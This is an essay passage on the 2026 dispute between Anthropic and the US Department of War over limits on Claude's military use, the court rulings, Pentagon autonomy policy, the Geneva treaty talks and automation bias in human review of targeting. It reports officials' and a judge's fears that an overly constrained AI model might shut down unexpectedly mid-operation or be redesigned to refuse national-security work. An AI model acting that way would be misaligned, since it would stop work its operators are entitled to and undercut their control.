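US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not check whether the military followed these terms, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The Department did not object to the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

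That autumn the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, issued his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", it orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. It also justifies quick adoption by claiming that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than AI that does not behave quite as intended.

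Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

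Amodei (2026) refused the Department of War on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

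Amodei's statement includes no failure rate or test results, so it doesn't establish how reliable a system would need to be. Later evidence supports his position. In October the best model still got nearly half of the everyday scenes in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* wrong, though a weapon's sensors would supply different images from those in the test.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Department's formal reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation,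 and that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Two days later he emailed Amodei a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Department has installed it, which addresses a worry any armed force would have, that its software might stop working in the middle of an operation. An installed model does not change, and the Department and its cloud suppliers test each new one before approving it. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had warned that such a model might contain hidden biases. If he is right, that is also a reason not to let any company's black-box model choose targets.

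Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable, given Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking military operations. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes his view that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to keep the model from doing national security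 work.

Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), adds that Anthropic's motives made no difference under the majority's reading. It reports that Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

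On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Michael said in September that about 90% of the Department's classified AI work had gone to other suppliers, and that the work on Maven, its targeting software, had moved months before (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning*, 2026). He said the Department needed software it could use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

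The two sides were fighting over who gets to judge whether Claude can be trusted to select targets. Neither court decided whether it can, and the Department did not need to show that it can. The Department has a respectable case, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the Department. Yet a supplier knows things about its product that a buyer may not, and a buyer in a hurry has little reason to look for them.

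### The Department's own rule

Without Anthropic's terms, the law of war and the Department's internal rules still apply. The main internal rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. For a ship's missile defence, the judgment might consist of a captain deciding when to switch the gun to automatic.

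The directive also requires realistic testing. Developers have to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and that it stays within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it should stop the attack or get further input from its operator. When machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the developers must test it again. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

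On paper, this addresses many of the failures that sceptics of machine common sense describe. For instance, the marines under the cardboard box were taking countermeasures, and a team that had to try to fool its own robot would probably have found that trick, though it would not have found all of them.

The directive has two large gaps. First, it covers only weapons, so software that only proposes targets falls outside it, even if the person approving them hardly looks. Second, it is only a policy, which the Department can rewrite without anyone else's approval, and the deputy head of the Department can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress could close the second gap by putting the testing requirements into the annual defence bill. That would also answer the complaint that a private company was setting limits on the armed forces, because elected legislators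 would be setting them instead.

### The talks in Geneva

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the hopes before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

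The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text before states decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had pressed for rules in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

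Russia's argument is partly right, because the principle of distinction already rules out a weapon that cannot tell fighters from civilians. But each state judges its own weapons in secret and wants them to pass. A treaty could replace that judgment with a simpler test, such as whether the weapon is designed to attack people. This test would be easier to apply but still hard to police, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting that no inspector could see from outside.

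Supporters could also negotiate a treaty in another forum that doesn't require everyone's consent. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The countries best able to build autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty on them. JURIST, citing a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that 98 states support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

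### Whether a supervisor restores the missing common sense

The ICRC calls for "meaningful human control", and the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment. Both approaches depend on a person being able to supply the common sense that the machine lacks. This is sound in principle, because people are much better than current models at reading an everyday scene, but in practice a person working with a computer reasons differently from one working alone.

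Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer suggests without properly checking it against other evidence. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator. Students had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always accurate.

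On a few occasions the computer failed to announce an event. Students with the computer noticed 59% of these events, while students who had only the gauges noticed 97%. On other occasions the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. In both cases, the screen showed all the information students needed to avoid the mistake.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, found the same tendency in professionals as in the students in the simulator. In the study, 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time, and even the most experienced did so only 46% of the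 time.

Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are mistakes. Reviewers who caught mistakes as often as the most experienced radiologists would let 54 through, and reviewers who did as well as the least experienced would let 80 through. These numbers are only a rough guide, because grading a scan is different from approving a target. But they suggest that an armed force should measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch instead of assuming that the review works.

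The crudest measure is how often they refuse. If a share e of the proposed targets are mistakes and reviewers reject a share r, then even if every rejection is correct

share of mistakes caught ≤ r / e

If 10% of proposed targets are mistakes and reviewers reject 1% of proposals, they catch at most one mistake in ten. A high rejection rate is weaker evidence of how well they review, since they may be rejecting correct proposals. Airport security uses a better test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. An armed force could do the same in exercises by including schools and aid workers' cars among the proposed targets.

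To catch the machine's mistakes, reviewers need time, which the Patriot crews in 2003 did not have. They also need information that did not come through the machine, such as a recent photograph to compare with an old file, and the power to refuse without first persuading a superior or suffering for it afterwards. Even all three may not be enough. The analysts in Kabul had hours of video and were not under pressure from a machine, but they were still wrong.

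People can also use their judgment in advance by limiting where and when a weapon may operate, much as a taxi company keeps its driverless cars out of snow. This works for missile defence at sea, but it can't work in a city, where the facts that matter, such as who is standing in a doorway, change from minute to minute.

### Twenty seconds

The best-known account of human review in wartime concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 were not militants. One officer recalled spending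 about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

If the officers' account is accurate, the review failed on at least two of the three conditions. Nobody can examine a life in 20 seconds. Some arithmetic makes clear why an army might allow so little time. For 37,000 names,

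37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

37,000 × 30 minutes = 18,500 hours

Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day would finish in less than a day and a half at the first rate, but would need almost four months at the second. With real review, the army would lose most of the speed that makes such a system attractive.

The information was also inadequate. Checking that a target is male catches only the mistakes that involve women. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used his old phone. Many of these people would be men, so they would pass the check. The officers' power to refuse is harder to assess. One of them described his role as a "stamp of approval", which suggests he seldom used whatever power he had.

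The army's denial and the officers' account may both contain some truth, since a rule requiring independent checks does not guarantee that tired officers make them. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long each review took and how many targets the reviewers rejected. Any armed force that relies on human approval could keep such records, and a law could require it to show them to an inspector.

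### Objections that better machines would not answer

Improvements in AI would have opposite effects on the objections behind Anthropic's two limits. Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons because current systems are unreliable, an objection that better systems would remove. He opposed domestic mass surveillance because AI can assemble scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that objection would grow stronger as systems improve.

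Some, but not all, arguments against autonomous weapons depend on the machines being unreliable. Worries that a machine will mistake a school for a barracks, or fail to recognise a surrender, would end if machines came to make these judgments more reliably than soldiers in realistic tests.

One argument for limits is about accountability. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander could not predict what it would do. The machine cannot be punished in any way that matters to it. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can fairly be blamed, using the weapon is wrong.

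Lawmakers could make the commander who switches the weapon on answer for whatever it does. This would give commanders a strong reason not to use a weapon they don't understand, though it may seem harsh. A human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake either, as the long wait for the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab suggests. Improving the weapon might make Sparrow's problem worse in one respect, because as its obvious mistakes disappear, the ones that remain will be those nobody could have foreseen, which are the hardest to blame on a commander.

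Another objection is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a decision to kill someone should come from a person who can grasp what a life is worth. On this view, a machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets treats them as objects, however accurate it is. Critics answer that firing an artillery shell from 20 miles away at people one never sees is no more respectful, and that victims would care more about surviving than about whether a human made the decision.

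Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers kill ten civilians in every 1,000 strikes and a future machine kills five. Someone who holds that dignity forbids using the machine must accept five extra deaths in every 1,000 strikes. People disagree about whether to accept this, and tests of common sense cannot settle the question. Some defenders of the view do accept it, as most people accept that police should not torture suspects even when it might save lives. Others treat dignity as one consideration among several, and they would have to say how many lives it outweighs.

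Better understanding would not have protected the girl scouting for the Taliban, and it would not resolve the worry about power either. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs willing soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Machines with excellent social understanding would be better at finding the crowd's leaders, but no more likely to refuse unless someone had built them to.

A state that fears mistakes and a state that objects to machines killing people at all can support the same ban on autonomous weapons today. If a weapon ever outperforms soldiers in realistic tests, only the first will have a reason to lift the ban. The treaty's drafters in Geneva will therefore have to decide whether evidence of reliability should be grounds for changing the rules.
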